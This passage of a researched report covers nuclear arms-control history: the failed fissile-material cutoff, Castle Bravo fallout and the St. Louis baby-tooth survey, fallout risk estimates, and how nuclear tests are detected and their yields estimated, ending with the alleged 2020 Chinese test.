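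Britain was also behind, and it reacted much as the Soviet Union did. In April 1958 it told the Americans that even a temporary shutdown of its nuclear plants could mean economic ruin. A month later it said it could accept a cutoff with proper verification if the United States supplied the material to complete Britain's weapons programme. The United States agreed that summer to share weapons information, and later supplied material too, but Britain still would not support a cutoff in 1964. The United States could hardly offer the Soviet Union the same help.

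The cutoff therefore ran into trouble with the Soviet Union, which by 1960 had the bomb but was still catching up, making it neither a leader nor a newcomer. No cutoff between the superpowers could work without its consent.

### Production stopped without a treaty

In 1964 President Johnson cut American production of fissile material without waiting for an agreement. He said the country had so much that making more would be wasteful and possibly provocative. American production of weapon-grade uranium had peaked at about 80 tonnes a year in the early 1960s, according to Scientific American's *Stopping the Production of Fissile Materials for Weapons* (1985). After 1964 the United States added no more of this uranium to its weapons stockpile, but it kept making plutonium in fewer reactors.

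The American government did not become keener on a treaty as its need for new material fell. By the late 1960s the Joint Chiefs were saying they could not rule out that a treaty would put the United States at a significant disadvantage. Glenn Seaborg, who then ran the Atomic Energy Commission, later explained that the cutoff had become less attractive because the American lead was shrinking rapidly. When the subject came up in March 1969, President Nixon said to "let it rest there", and the proposal soon disappeared from American arms control policy. In 1982, when the two arsenals were roughly equal, the Soviet foreign minister suggested halting production as an early stage of disarmament, but this time the Americans were the ones planning to make more material.

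The end of the Cold War left the major nuclear powers with more fissile material than they wanted. The United States had stopped making plutonium in 1988, mainly for environmental reasons, and in July 1992 President George H. W. Bush announced that it would make no more fissile material for weapons. Russia, Britain and France also announced an end to production. Von Hippel (1999) reported in *The FMCT and Cuts in Fissile Material Stockpiles* that China was thought to have stopped but had made no public commitment.

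A treaty then looked close. The UN General Assembly called for one by consensus in December 1993. In March 1995 the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating body in Geneva, adopted the Shannon mandate, named after the Canadian diplomat who drafted it, for talks on a non-discriminatory and verifiable ban. Governments could not agree whether the ban should cover existing stocks, so the mandate let any of them raise the issue once the talks began. Many non-aligned countries wanted deep cuts in those stocks. Indonesia's ambassador complained that ignoring the stocks would turn the cutoff into "a mere non-proliferation measure". The five established nuclear powers wanted to deal with their stocks among themselves.

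Von Hippel thought that negotiations might finally begin in 1999. In 2010 the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty were still asking the Conference to start. By then, according to Burr, the main obstacle was Pakistan, which wanted time to build up its stock and catch up with India. Some analysts suspected that China was also unenthusiastic and was hiding behind Pakistan. The Conference works by consensus, so a single government can block it. As of December 2026, the cutoff is still only a proposal.

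### Poor visibility or unequal stocks

Both problems were real, and in 1961 American officials cited both as reasons to expect a Soviet refusal. Each also made the other worse, since a state that is behind has more to fear from secret production by the leader. But the two problems changed at different times, so their effects can be partly separated.

Checking a cutoff between the superpowers became easier during the 1960s. In 1964 the Americans proposed to inspect enrichment plants only from outside, by measuring the electricity and uranium going in and the declared product coming out. In 1969 they dropped their demand for roving teams to search for hidden plants, partly because satellites had made them confident they could find large ones. Yet American interest faded as the Soviet Union caught up, which suggests that the difficulty of checking was not the main obstacle. The Joint Chiefs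 had likewise accepted the cutoff when they expected it to lock in a three-to-one lead, then doubted it as that lead shrank.

Cost was not a serious barrier by the 1990s either. The IAEA estimated in 1995 that inspecting all the civilian nuclear plants of the nuclear powers would cost $140 million a year. The United States alone had recently been spending about $2 billion a year making plutonium for weapons. In 2006 the George W. Bush administration proposed a treaty with no verification provisions. The proposal did not lead to agreement, though many governments wanted verification and so had a reason to dislike the draft.

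Unequal stocks seem to be the more important cause, at least among states that already had the bomb. But American officials valued these proposals as propaganda, and a State Department planner wrote in 1961 that the Soviets would probably refuse a cutoff "but our public posture would be improved". A proposal's failure is weaker evidence of what blocked agreement if the side making it expected a refusal. Still, Pakistan raised much the same objection half a century later, when nobody was proposing a cutoff to embarrass it.

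Hidden production is much harder to detect in a state seeking its first nuclear weapons than in a superpower. The *Scientific American* analysis treated a hidden programme as significant between the superpowers only if it produced about five tonnes of weapon-grade uranium a year, which would have taken some 100,000 centrifuges. The IAEA counts 25 kilograms as enough for one bomb, so five tonnes is enough for 200. A state trying to build its first few would need only a small fraction of those centrifuges and could house them in a much smaller plant.

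## Fallout from the Castle Bravo test

Many people campaigned against nuclear tests, but few outside government campaigned for a cutoff in fissile material. The movement against tests grew largely out of the Bravo explosion of 1 March 1954, when the United States set off a hydrogen bomb on a reef at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Bravo was the first test in the Castle series. The planners expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, about a thousand times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Bravo is still the largest American test, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014).

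### The islanders and the fishermen

The bomb went off almost at ground level. Its fireball vaporised about ten million tons of sand, coral and water, creating a radioactive cloud 100 miles wide, according to the National Security Archive's *Castle BRAVO at 70*. Much of this debris soon fell on nearby islands. The largest Soviet explosion, in 1961, was more than three times as powerful but produced much less fallout, because its fireball never touched the ground.

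The people of Rongelap, an atoll 110 miles away, were exposed to the fallout for two days before the Americans moved them. In all, 236 islanders and 28 American servicemen had to leave. In April the Marshallese petitioned the UN for an end to tests in the area. The Americans replied that they had "no medical reason to expect any permanent after-effects". But according to the National Security Archive, the National Cancer Institute later estimated that fallout might account for 55 percent of the cancers among the 82 people exposed on Rongelap and nearby Ailinginae. For all Marshallese alive between 1948 and 1970, the estimate was up to 1.6 percent.

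The United States governed the islands and had tried to keep the whole test series out of the news. That became impossible after a Japanese tuna boat, the Lucky Dragon, reached port on 14 March with its 23 crewmen ill. The boat had been fishing 14 miles outside the American danger area, which the Navy had drawn to keep foreign observers away rather than to protect health. Later research put the crew's exposure at 290 roentgens, the radiation unit of the time. The limit for Atomic Energy Commission staff was 3.9 roentgens, and a single dose of about 500 is usually fatal.

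One crewman, Aikichi Kuboyama, died in September. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) says that radiation certainly played a part in his death, while the National Security Archive's later account says only that it may have aggravated a liver illness. The United States gave Kuboyama's widow about $2,800 and paid Japan $2 million for losses from the tests.

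The incident also made people afraid of their food. A West Coast cannery found three radioactive tuna from Japan that summer, and the State Department decided not to tell even its own embassy in Tokyo. Admiral Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission had tried to calm the public at a press conference in March, but then said that a hydrogen bomb could be made large enough to destroy any city.

### From the air to milk, bone and thyroid

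Most of the people who came to worry about fallout lived far from any test site. In *Effects of Radiation and Fallout*, the geneticist Crow (1957) explained to the public how fallout reached them. An explosion in the kiloton range leaves its debris in the lower atmosphere, where winds carry it around the world in four to seven weeks. Rain and snow bring most of it down within weeks, at roughly the latitude of the test. A megaton explosion pushes debris into the stratosphere, above the rain, and it spreads over the whole globe before it falls. Other governments can also use the debris to prove that a test took place.

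Iodine-131 from fallout settles on pasture, cows eat it with the grass, and it passes into their milk. When people drink the milk, the iodine concentrates in the thyroid, a small gland in the neck, which can receive 500 to 1,000 times the dose of any other organ, according to the National Academies. Children are at most risk because they drink more milk and their glands are still developing. The National Cancer Institute's *Get the Facts about Exposure to I-131 Radiation* explains that milk from a backyard cow was more dangerous than milk from a shop, because half of the iodine decays every eight days and shop milk had spent longer in processing and transport.

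Strontium-90 takes about 28 years to lose half its radioactivity. It is chemically similar to calcium, so it follows calcium from soil to grass to milk and then into growing bones, where it can stay for years. Its radiation travels only about a millimetre through the body, so nearly all the dose goes to the bone and the marrow inside it, which makes blood cells. Scientists feared that strontium would cause bone cancer and leukaemia.

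### The St. Louis baby teeth

Scientists had some measurements of strontium in American children by 1957, when Crow reported that the level in young children's bones was roughly three times that in adults'. But they still had little data on how people absorbed it. In 1958 a biochemist, Herman Kalckar, proposed a worldwide survey of baby teeth, and that December the Committee for Nuclear Information, a group of scientists and residents in St. Louis, began collecting them. The group's booklet, *Baby Tooth Survey*, describes how volunteers handed out forms through schools, libraries and drugstores. The group collected 10,000 teeth in one month of 1960. It eventually collected about 320,000, according to the UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity*.

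The crown of a tooth takes in strontium while it is forming and afterwards exchanges almost none, so it keeps a record of the child's diet in the first months of life. The laboratory's results are in Rosenthal, in *Implications of Environmental Strontium 90 Accumulation in Teeth and Bone of Children*. Among bottle-fed children, the strontium in a tooth was proportional to the strontium in local milk:

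*C*(tooth) = *K* × *C*(milk).

Both concentrations are per gram of calcium. *K* was 0.63 for incisors and 0.77 for second molars. Teeth from children born in 1952–54 averaged 0.45 picocuries per gram of calcium (a picocurie is about two radioactive decays a minute). Incisors formed in late 1963 and early 1964 averaged 10.6 picocuries per gram.

That is about a 24-fold rise. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland* gives the better-known figure of 50-fold, which compares children born in 1963 with those born in 1950, when the level was close to zero. The survey is good evidence that fallout was getting into children's bodies, but not that it made them ill, because nobody followed their health. Rosenthal wrote that the biological effect of such levels was unknown.

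It is easy to exaggerate the survey's part in the 1963 treaty. Eric Reiss, a physician from the project, presented its results to the Senate in support of the treaty. But children lose their first teeth at about six, so the teeth with the highest strontium levels were still in babies' mouths. The newest teeth available that year came from children born around 1957 and showed a roughly sixfold rise. Milk gave a more current reading, and strontium in St. Louis milk reached a monthly peak in June 1963, just before the treaty negotiations in Moscow. The survey probably mattered less for its data than for involving so many families and giving them a reason to think of fallout as something in their own children.

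### How a tiny risk becomes thousands of deaths

Scientists who agreed on the radiation doses could still describe the danger in opposite ways. The Federal Radiation Council's *Health Implications of Fallout from Nuclear Weapons Testing Through 1961* (1962), the US government's assessment, attributed much of the apparent disagreement to how people presented the numbers. They could give the extremely small risk to a single person or the much larger total for a whole population.

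The council's estimate for leukaemia illustrates this. The disease killed about 12,000 Americans a year, or 840,000 over a 70-year lifespan. The council supposed that natural radiation might cause up to a tenth of these cases, or 84,000, through a lifetime dose to the bone marrow of about 7,000 millirem. Fallout from all the tests up to 1961 would add about 175 millirem. If harm is proportional to dose, the number of extra cases is

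84,000 × (175 / 7,000) = 2,100.

The council rounded this to 2,000, or about 30 a year. In a country of about 180 million people, each person's chance of being one of the 2,000 was about 1 in 90,000.

Crow made a similar calculation for inherited damage across the world. If everybody received 0.1 roentgen over thirty years, roughly the dose from testing at the mid-1950s rate, the radiation would cause serious physical or mental defects in about 8,000 children in the next generation. Over all later generations the number would be 80,000. Crow warned that these figures might be far off, since he had assumed that human genes respond to radiation as mouse genes do. But he thought that if all the victims could be gathered in one place, everyone would call it a horrible tragedy.

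The best-known modern estimate of cancer deaths from fallout is in the CDC and National Cancer Institute's *A Feasibility Study of the Health Consequences to the American Population* (2001), which covers tests by all countries from 1951 to 1962. The two agencies used the average dose Americans received from fallout outside their bodies, mostly on the ground, to estimate that this exposure would cause about 11,000 extra cancer deaths among everyone who lived in the country between 1951 and 2000. The CDC's *Questions and Answers About A Feasibility Study of the Health Consequences* compares this with about 40 million cancer deaths expected anyway over 75 years. Fallout would thus account for roughly one cancer death in 3,600, far too few to notice in the death records.

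The estimate of 11,000 deaths leaves out most of the harm from contaminated food. Earlier government research had predicted between 11,300 and 212,000 thyroid cancers from the iodine released in Nevada, of which about 1,000 to 21,000 would be fatal. IEER, a research institute that campaigns on nuclear issues, added the radiation doses from inside the body and estimated about 17,000 deaths in total.

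For leukaemia, the 2001 figures come to about 1,650 deaths, close to the council's upper estimate of 2,000 four decades earlier. Both estimates extrapolate from the effects of high doses to those of very low ones, so their agreement offers only limited reassurance.

### The dispute over low doses

Much of the evidence on radiation and cancer came from people who had received large doses quickly, such as the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, whereas fallout delivered tiny doses over years. If harm is proportional to dose, even at very low doses, the calculations above are roughly right. If there is a threshold below which radiation does no harm, fallout may have caused no cancer in most countries. The Federal Radiation Council therefore gave zero as the lower end of its range for leukaemia.

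Experiments on fruit flies and other species had shown that mutations increase in direct proportion to radiation dose, and Crow reported that geneticists were convinced no level was safe. He said nobody knew whether this was also true of cancer, although leukaemia among Japanese atomic bomb survivors seemed to increase linearly with dose. Later work with mice complicated the genetic estimates by suggesting that a dose received slowly causes only about a sixth as many mutations as the same dose received at once.

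More recent studies of people have not settled the matter. *Assessment of Differentiated Thyroid Carcinomas in French Polynesia After Atmospheric Nuclear Tests* compared 395 people who had thyroid cancer with 555 who did not, and found no clear link between the disease and the radiation dose from French tests. But it estimated that the tests accounted for only 2.3 percent of the lifetime risk of thyroid cancer, and a study of that size could easily miss so small an effect.

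In 1957 a committee of the Federation of American Scientists concluded that calling the danger from fallout either "negligible" or "alarming" was an oversimplification. It thought decisions about testing should give fallout moderate weight but depend mainly on other grounds. This was a sensible reading of the evidence, but it gave too little weight to the fact that the people at risk had not agreed to it, and most of them lived in countries that gained nothing from the tests. This made fallout politically different from X-rays or car accidents.

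### The campaign against testing

Protests began within weeks of Bravo, and India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to all tests. President Eisenhower worried that the tests were hurting America's reputation. In May 1954 he told the National Security Council, "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers." He thought accepting a moratorium would put the Russians in a difficult position. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had already advised against one, saying the political advantages would be brief and the military disadvantages far-reaching. Eisenhower was reluctant to overrule the Atomic Energy Commission, and testing continued.

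The commission denied that open-air tests harmed anyone's health and attacked people who said otherwise. Burr and Montford point out that its own internal studies were raising questions about strontium in food. According to the newspaper report *Effect of Fallout*, by 1959 even the commission's head of biology and medicine, Charles Dunham, was telling Congress that past tests might cause 500 "greater or lesser tragedies" a year in the United States for the next thirty years, counting cancers, stillbirths and inherited defects. His testimony gave the public less reason to trust the commission's reassurances.

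Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president, made a test ban an issue in the 1956 election. Eisenhower beat him easily, so fallout was hardly a deciding issue for voters. Pressure from scientists and foreign governments was harder to dismiss. In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the UN a petition against testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists.

The UN had also set up a scientific committee of 15 countries to study radiation. In May 1958 the American ambassador to the UN, Henry Cabot Lodge, warned Washington about the committee's draft report in a secret telegram, the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 1310 From USUN*. He noted that the draft put the danger from tests well below that from medical and natural radiation, but he expected people to oppose any danger from tests, "no matter how small". On the draft's most pessimistic assumptions, continued testing could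 cause 2,000 to 30,000 cases of leukaemia a year. Lodge advised that if the government was moving towards suspending tests, it should say so before the report came out.

The report, released on 10 August, described fallout as a new and largely unknown hazard that the people exposed could not control, and concluded that ending the contamination would benefit human health. The committee was more cautious than its critics had feared. It said its estimates might be too high or too low, and it voted 10 to 3 against a Soviet proposal to demand an immediate end to tests, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Stopping A-Tests Would Benefit Health*. Twelve days later Eisenhower offered to suspend American testing for a year. The Soviet halt that spring and a separate conference on detecting tests, which had finished the day before his announcement, influenced the timing at least as much. Still,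 Lodge's telegram was private, so it is good evidence that American officials took the pressure over health seriously.

President Kennedy used the same argument to win support for the treaty in July 1963. CounterPunch's *Nuclear Fallout and Baby Teeth* (2022) quotes him speaking of "children and grandchildren with cancer in their bones". He said their number might seem statistically small, but that this was not a statistical issue.

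### Why fallout explains only a partial ban

No comparable campaign could have formed against stockpiles. A stored warhead does not contaminate anyone's milk. Making plutonium for warheads did, because the Hanford works released iodine-131 for years, but the releases were secret and Americans did not learn of their scale until 1986. By contrast, everybody knew about the test explosions, and scientists anywhere could measure the fallout. A similar movement against AI training runs would need a public harm that people could trace to the training itself.

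Fallout explains the terms of the 1963 treaty well. One of the treaty's stated aims was to end "the contamination of man's environment by radioactive substances", according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Limited or Partial Test Ban Treaty (LTBT/PTBT)* (2016), and it banned tests where they contaminated most. The ban reduced contamination. Strontium in St. Louis milk fell by more than half between early 1964 and 1967, even though France and China were still testing in the open air.

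But governments could answer objections to fallout by changing how they tested instead of stopping. They could explode bombs higher above the ground, or design them to get more of their energy from fusion, which leaves less radioactive debris. Moving tests underground was the most complete solution, because it kept nearly all the debris out of the air and still let designers learn most of what they wanted to know. The public mostly lost interest once the superpowers had done this.

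Fallout doesn't explain the treaty's timing very well either. In 1959, when the health campaign was already strong, the United States first suggested a ban that would exempt underground tests. Khrushchev rejected this until the late spring of 1963. In the meantime both sides resumed testing, with more than 200 explosions in 1961 and 1962. If public fear of fallout had been enough to produce a treaty, it should have done so before the worst of the contamination.

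The negotiators had spent most of those years trying to ban underground tests as well, an effort that had little to do with fallout. Fallout also cannot explain the 1996 treaty, which came more than thirty years after the superpowers stopped testing in the open air.

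## How nuclear explosions are detected

Fallout harmed people far from the test sites, but it was also proof to other governments that someone had tested a weapon. A nuclear explosion can also send seismic waves through rock, sound through water and air, and light and radiation into space. Each of these signals travels better in some surroundings than in others, so how easily a test can be detected depends mostly on where it takes place.

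Detection means noticing that an event occurred, and usually working out where. Identification means establishing that it was a nuclear explosion rather than an earthquake, a mine blast or a meteor. The difference was very important in the test ban talks, because a government could hardly accuse another of cheating because of an unexplained tremor.

### Radioactive particles and gases

A nuclear explosion splits uranium or plutonium atoms into lighter radioactive ones. In the open air, many of these stick to dust and drift with the wind. A monitoring station pumps air through a filter, and a detector measures the gamma rays coming from the filter. Each radioactive substance gives off gamma rays of particular energies, so analysts can tell which ones are present. Some decay much faster than others, so their proportions give a rough date for the explosion. Analysts use weather records to trace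 the air back towards its source.

Fresh radioactive debris is the best proof that an explosion was nuclear, since earthquakes and chemical explosions don't produce any. But it can take days or weeks to reach a monitoring station, and it shows only roughly where the explosion happened.

Rock traps nearly all the particles from an underground explosion. Xenon, a gas that hardly reacts with anything, can still seep to the surface through cracks. But half of the most commonly measured kind decays in about five days, and reactors and medical isotope factories release it too. A well-sealed test may leak too little to detect. *Summing up the nuclear test in North Korea on 3 September 2017*, by the Norwegian test-monitoring foundation NORSAR, notes that no station in the international network had detected radioactive material from that explosion by the time of writing, although it was North Korea's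 largest.

### Sound in water and air

A layer of water in the deep ocean traps sound and carries it for thousands of kilometres. Underwater microphones can record it, and seismometers on islands can pick it up when it hits the coast and continues through the rock. According to the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), an assessment for the US government, underwater nuclear explosions as small as one ton can be detected this way. Confirming that an explosion was nuclear still takes a sample of water or air, which any country's ships can collect in most of the ocean.

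An explosion in the atmosphere produces infrasound, pressure waves too low for people to hear. These waves lose little energy as they travel and can cross an ocean. A station has several pressure sensors spread over the ground, and the order in which the wave reaches them gives its direction. Bearings from two or more stations give a location. *Monitoring Technologies*, published by the CTBTO, which runs the monitoring network for the 1996 treaty, lists volcanoes, storms, meteors, aircraft and rocket launches as other sources of infrasound. Infrasound can therefore locate an explosion in the air, but other evidence is needed to show that it was nuclear.

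### Satellites

A nuclear explosion in the air flashes twice. The fireball shines for a fraction of a second, the shock wave briefly hides it, and then it shines again. Satellites can look for this double flash and the accompanying burst of radio energy. An explosion in space has no air around it to form a fireball, so satellites look directly for the X-rays, gamma rays and neutrons it emits.

The National Research Council points out that these sensors are not part of the international network. They are national technical means, so the states that have them can keep the data to themselves. The sensors cannot detect a sealed underground explosion, although ordinary satellite cameras can show new tunnels and drilling at a test site beforehand.

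### Telling explosions from earthquakes

Monitoring underground tests depends mainly on seismic waves. The fastest are P-waves, which push and pull the rock in the direction they travel. S-waves shake it from side to side and move at about 60 percent of that speed. Other waves travel along the Earth's surface. Analysts compare the waves' arrival times at different stations to work out where and when they started.

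Nuclear explosions are hard to pick out because so many earthquakes and mine blasts also shake the ground. An international summary regularly lists more than 600 earthquakes a day, and mines use several million tons of explosives a year. On average, about 21 seismic events a day exceed magnitude 4, and the number grows roughly tenfold for each one-unit drop in magnitude.

Analysts can easily rule out many seismic events by their depth, since an event more than about 10 kilometres down is very unlikely to be an explosion. For the rest, they rely on the different ways explosions and earthquakes produce waves. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction at once, which makes strong P-waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which makes stronger S-waves and surface waves. At long range, analysts compare an event's body-wave magnitude, which they measure from the P-waves,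 with its surface-wave magnitude. A shallow earthquake will have a larger surface-wave magnitude than an explosion with the same body-wave magnitude.

The surface waves from small events disappear into the background noise. Seismologists can instead use the ratio of P-waves to S-waves at high frequencies, recorded at stations within about 1,600 kilometres. This method became routine only in the 2000s. *Discrimination of the DPRK underground explosions and their aftershocks* (2017) used it to separate North Korea's tests from the small tremors that followed them.

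Seismic waves cannot show whether an explosion was nuclear or chemical. This matters a lot at 20 tons but hardly at all at 50 kilotons, because nobody sets off 50,000 tons of conventional explosive in a single instant.

### How large was North Korea's 2017 test?

North Korea carried out six underground tests between 2006 and 2017. The first had a magnitude of only 4.08, according to *Distinguishing the aftershock sequences of the DPRK5 and DPRK6 underground nuclear tests* (2021). The last was so large that a tremor of magnitude 4.11 followed eight and a half minutes later, probably from the collapse of the cavity the explosion had made.

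The waves from the 2017 explosion took 11 minutes to reach NORSAR's instruments, 7,360 kilometres away. NORSAR measured a magnitude of 6.1 and estimated the yield with a standard formula:

magnitude = 0.75 × log₁₀(*Y*) + *k*.

*Y* is the yield in kilotons, and *k* depends on how well the rock at a test site, and the Earth beneath it, carries seismic waves. To find *k*, scientists need explosions of known yield at the same site, and North Korea has not published reliable figures for any of its tests. NORSAR therefore borrowed a value of 4.3 from Novaya Zemlya, the Russian test site in the Arctic. This gives

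*Y* = 10^((6.1 − 4.3) / 0.75) = 10^2.4 ≈ 250 kilotons.

The estimated yield depends heavily on *k*. The National Research Council gives a value of 4.45 for Lop Nur, the Chinese test site, and for the old Soviet site in eastern Kazakhstan, and it expects seismic waves to travel about as well from North Korea. A *k* of 4.45 gives a yield of about 160 kilotons, while the value for Nevada, 4.05, would give about 540 kilotons.

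The magnitude is uncertain too. USGS's *M 6.3 Nuclear Explosion* (2017), the US Geological Survey's record of the test, gives 6.3 rather than 6.1. With NORSAR's *k*, that would raise the estimated yield from 250 to about 460 kilotons. An error of 0.1 in the magnitude changes the estimate by more than a third.

A later study narrowed the estimated yield of the 2017 test to between 148 and 328 kilotons, with a best estimate of about 250, by using all six North Korean explosions to work out how the site affects the signal (AGU, *2017 North Korean nuclear test order of magnitude larger than previous tests*, 2019). Earlier published estimates had ranged from 30 to 300 kilotons, and American intelligence reportedly favoured 140. Outsiders could be sure within minutes that something very large had happened in North Korea, but two years later they still knew its size only to within a factor of about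 two.

A wrong value of *k* can also make a state appear to break a limit it is obeying. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration suspected the Soviet Union of exceeding the 150-kiloton limit agreed in 1974, because Soviet tests produced larger signals than American tests of known yield. But the hot rock deep under Nevada weakens seismic waves, while the old, cold rock under Kazakhstan carries them well. By the formula above, a legal 150-kiloton test in Kazakhstan has a magnitude of about 6.1, which someone using the Nevada value would have read as about 510 kilotons. Seismologists suspected this difference between the sites, and American and Soviet scientists confirmed it later that decade by measuring joint tests at both.

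### What the United States could detect in 1961

The negotiators of the 1963 treaty had much poorer instruments. In March 1961 a panel of scientists and officials under James Fisk, the president of Bell Laboratories, assessed them for the new Kennedy administration. *Letter from Fisk to McCloy, March 21* reported that the United States already had acoustic, seismic, electromagnetic and radioactivity sensors around the Soviet Union. It had a 60 to 90 percent chance of both detecting and identifying explosions of 5 kilotons or more in the lower atmosphere over the Soviet Union or China.

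The same sensors had a similar chance of detecting underground explosions above 5 to 10 kilotons in the Soviet Union, but the panel knew of no way to identify an underground nuclear explosion from its seismic signals alone. Seismologists could sometimes show that an event was an earthquake, but any event they couldn't rule out remained a possible test.

The panel also assessed the international network then under negotiation, which would have 170 stations, 21 of them on Soviet soil. The panel estimated that after six years, this network would still leave 30 to 60 events a year unidentified in the Soviet Union above magnitude 4.75, which the panel took to be equivalent to about 20 kilotons. Above magnitude 4.35, or about 5 kilotons, it would leave 130 to 180 unidentified each year.

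Concentrating the stations in the areas with the most earthquakes might have cut these numbers to 14–18 and 46–60. But the panel warned that all such figures could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, partly because the number of earthquakes varies greatly from year to year.

Inspectors would have had to visit the site of each unidentified event to determine what it was. The network could narrow the location to an area of 200 to 500 square kilometres at best, and the panel could not quantify the inspectors' chances of finding anything there. It thought their chances would be much better if they already had a strong reason for suspicion.

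Intelligence could supply some of that reason. Over the previous twelve years it had helped the United States learn where and when the Soviet Union was preparing tests. The panel expected it to be less useful against a government that was hiding its tests, but thought Soviet officials would overestimate how much the Americans could find out. A detection system can therefore deter some cheating that it would not catch, though the panel did not try to estimate how much.

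### Muffled explosions

Scientists raised another doubt in 1959. If a bomb goes off in a large underground cavity instead of in tightly packed rock, the pressure spreads out before it reaches the walls, so the explosion damages the rock less and sends out weaker seismic waves. Specialists call this decoupling.

At the time, nobody knew how much muffling a test in an underground cavity would help a country cheat. Fisk's panel assumed that it could make an explosion look 300 times smaller, and deliberately ignored whether anyone could build the cavity. On that assumption, a test in the least favourable parts of the Soviet Union would have to be several hundred kilotons, rather than about 1, for the planned network to have an even chance of locating it. Opponents of a complete test ban could cite this calculation. Supporters could cite the panel's view that muffling even a 50-kiloton test would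 take years of preparation and cost several times as much as an ordinary test.

Later experiments found smaller reductions. Liang cites a factor of 70 as the largest on record, in salt, and 20 to 40 as the likely range for harder rock. Anyone hiding a test this way would also have to predict the effect correctly the first time and keep radioactive gas from leaking out. Kitov, a seismologist, considers leaks a serious risk in hard rock, but notes that seismometers outside the Soviet Union did not record one muffled explosion there (Kitov 2026, *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*).

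Muffling has therefore never been shown to be easy, but it is possible. In the early 1960s, the possibility was enough to cast doubt on whether a ban on underground tests could be checked from outside the country.

### What the 1963 treaty banned and what it spared

The treaty's terms largely follow these differences. The table compares the terms with the Fisk panel's judgment, two years earlier, of what the United States could do with its own sensors.

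| Place of test | Chance of detection in 1961 | Could it be identified as nuclear? | 1963 treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower atmosphere (up to 10 km) | 60–90% for 5 kilotons or more over the USSR or China | Yes, with the same probability | Banned |
| Under water | 60–90% for about 0.5–1 kiloton near the USSR | Uncertain | Banned |
| High altitude and space | Almost none | Almost never | Banned |
| Underground | 60–90% above 5–10 kilotons in the USSR | No | Allowed |

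Tests in the lower atmosphere and underground fit the visibility explanation well. The sensors could detect explosions of roughly the same size in both places, but only those in the air left debris that other countries could collect outside the testing country. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2013) says the treaty left out underground tests partly because of doubts about detecting cheating.

The ban on tests in space is a harder case, because in 1961 the United States could hardly detect them. The panel thought that even a megaton explosion at an extreme altitude would escape notice. But the US government was already planning sensors that by 1965 would have a substantial chance of detecting a 5-kiloton explosion at high altitude. It could also detect the rocket launches needed to put a bomb in space. Secret tests far out in space would also have been expensive, at about $100 million for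 the preparations and more than $10 million for each further launch.

Both sides also had reason to want such tests stopped because the explosions could damage satellites. In 1962, an American explosion at an altitude of 400 kilometres damaged satellites at great distances, according to the National Academies.

Negotiators needed to be able to look for banned tests from their own territory, the open sea or orbit, even if they could not yet detect every one. Every kind of test the treaty banned met this condition, or was expected to. Underground tests, which it did not ban, failed to meet it because settling a doubtful case meant sending people to the site.

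But the table cannot show that visibility was the cause. Underground tests also released the least fallout, and the weapons laboratories most wanted to keep them, so exempting them would have suited a government that cared only about fallout or only about its own weapons programme.

### The CTBT monitoring network

The 1996 treaty also bans underground tests, which are much harder to detect. The network that monitors the treaty has 170 seismic stations, 11 for underwater sound, 60 for infrasound and 80 for radioactive material, according to CTBTO's *International Monitoring System*. With its laboratories, it will have 337 facilities when complete, of which 307 were certified by February 2026. Fifty of the seismic stations send data to Vienna continuously, and analysts consult the other 120 when they need a closer look at an event.

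At each seismic station, a computer compares the signal's average strength over a short period with its average over a longer one. When the ratio jumps, the computer registers an arrival. Software in Vienna then looks for sets of arrivals that could have come from the same event, and analysts check the results before publishing them in a bulletin for member states. Many stations are arrays, groups of sensors whose readings can be added together to bring out a weak signal. In ideal conditions, an array of 16 sensors can detect a signal a quarter the size of the smallest one a single sensor can detect.

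The treaty leaves member states, not the CTBTO, to judge whether anybody has broken it. The CTBTO can screen out events that are clearly earthquakes and give technical advice, and states can add evidence from their own satellites and seismometers. The United States has better monitoring than the CTBTO's network, but much of it is secret, so the network's data are often more useful for convincing other governments.

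The network detected all six North Korean tests (Floyd 2026, *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*). It can often detect explosions smaller than its usual threshold of about 500 tonnes. The National Research Council estimated in 2012 that seismologists could detect unmuffled explosions of about 200 tons from long range and about 20 tons in regions with stations nearby. Much of the gap between these estimates and the 500-tonne threshold is probably because a worldwide figure has to cover places with few stations and noisy ground.

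Detection has improved greatly since 1961, even for muffled explosions. A summary by the National Academies concluded that anyone testing secretly in Asia, Europe, North Africa or North America would have to keep the explosion below 1 kiloton, even in a perfect cavity, to hold the network's chance of detecting it to 10 percent. Fisk's panel had feared that muffling might hide explosions hundreds of times larger.

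However, the network depends on its host countries. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, from the Polish research institute PISM, reports that the US State Department complained in 2020 that China had blocked access to its seismic sensors.

### Accusations of secret tests

In November 2025 President Trump said in a television interview that Russia and China were testing in secret. The alleged Chinese test of 22 June 2020 shows the network's limits, because the explosion, if there was one, was probably far too small for the network to identify.

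The U.S. claim that China conducted a secret nuclear test relies largely on a station in Kazakhstan, about 450 miles from Lop Nur, that recorded an event of magnitude 2.75. Christopher Yeaw of the State Department said there was very little chance that the event was anything but an explosion, and that China had muffled it (Brumfiel, 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*). He would not say whether the United States had other evidence.

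At Lop Nur, with the adjustment that the National Research Council recommends for very small explosions (multiplying by 1 instead of 0.75), the formula for yield gives

*Y* = 10^(2.75 − 4.45) = 10^(−1.7) ≈ 0.02 kilotons,

or about 20 tons. This agrees with Ben Dando of NORSAR, who told Brumfiel that an ordinary nuclear explosion of that magnitude might be equivalent to tens of tons. If muffling in hard rock had reduced the signal by a factor of 20 to 40, the real yield would have been 400 to 800 tons. That would be enough to check some new weapon designs, while 20 tons would be useful mainly for safety tests and simple low-yield weapons. So the military importance of the event depends almost entirely on a cavity that nobody outside China has seen.

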